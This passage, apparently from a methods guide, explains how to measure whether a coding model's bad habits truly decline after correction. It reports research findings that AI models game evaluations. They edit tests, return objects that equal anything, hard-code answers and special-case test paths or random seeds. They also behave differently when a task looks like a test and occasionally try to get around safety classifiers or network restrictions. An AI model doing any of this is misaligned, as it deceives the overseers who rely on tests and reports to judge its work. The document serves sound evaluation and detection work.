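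The system-card rates are all multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a set of 40 problems with one attempt each, although that is a guess. With 40 problems, the difference between 45% and 37.5% would be three problems and could easily be chance. The fall from 37.5% to 12.5% would be ten problems, which is much harder to explain by chance.

### When another habit takes its place

A correction can lower one habit while another rises. In this invented example, each output has at most one fault:

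| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all that returns a default | 20% | 5% |
| Default supplied without an `except` line | 5% | 14% |
| Necessary error handling left out | 3% | 9% |
| Any of these | 28% | 28% |

A developer who counted only catch-alls would report a fall of three quarters, although just as many outputs are faulty as before.

Cheating could also go undetected if an evaluator checks for only one method. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used several methods. One was to return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but left the other methods available, so an evaluator who counted only edited tests would have reported no cheating even if a model had used the others.

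The results from *EvilGenie* also depend on which faults the evaluator counts. On problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers only 2.1% of the time, but 20.7% of the time it wrote a heuristic solution, which works for many inputs without solving the general problem. For example, a heuristic solution might return 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right, which is close to an invented default. A later round of testing included models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and reward hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. The researchers caution that the hacking may have shifted to harder problems than the benchmark contains.

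Evaluators can check for substitution by measuring related faults before and after the correction, on both easy and hard tasks, and reporting the share of outputs with at least one of them. Testing more faults produces more false alarms. With ten independent faults, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one appears to change when none has. Testing each at 0.5% prevents most of these errors but raises the number of tasks needed from 196 to about 333.

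A checklist can't include faults nobody has thought of, so programmers should also read some outputs without one. If a fault occurs in 3% of outputs, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, though the reader still has to notice it.

### When the model recognises the test

A model might also avoid the habit only when a task looks like an evaluation. This is plausible because, in experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models' beliefs about the grader affected the style of code they wrote.

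An evaluator can check whether the habit is gone by presenting the same request in two settings. One looks like a benchmark, with a short problem statement and a folder of tests. The other is a working project with an ordinary history, open bug reports and a request worded as a colleague would write it. The model should show the habit equally often in both. If the rate is 2% in the first and 15% in the second, the lower figure is a poor guide to how often users will see the habit. The evaluator should vary the details across many tasks, because a single difference between the settings, such as file length, could explain the gap.

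Sometimes the finished code detects the test. In the training data that Rajan examined, one patch contained a special case for the exact path the test checked. Another identified the random numbers the test would generate and returned answers from a prepared table. Running the code again with different names, values and random seeds exposes both tricks.

A developer can also check ordinary use by sampling code from users who have agreed to share it and applying the same definition of the habit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes similar monitoring inside the company. It found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and occasional attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure cannot be compared with the 45% cheating rate on impossible problems, because it covers different behaviour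 and includes much routine work in which the model had no reason to break a rule. To avoid a similar problem when measuring needless error handling, the developer should count only code that does something that can fail, such as reading a file or querying a database. Otherwise the habit rate would drop whenever users asked for more code that cannot fail, even if the model had not changed.
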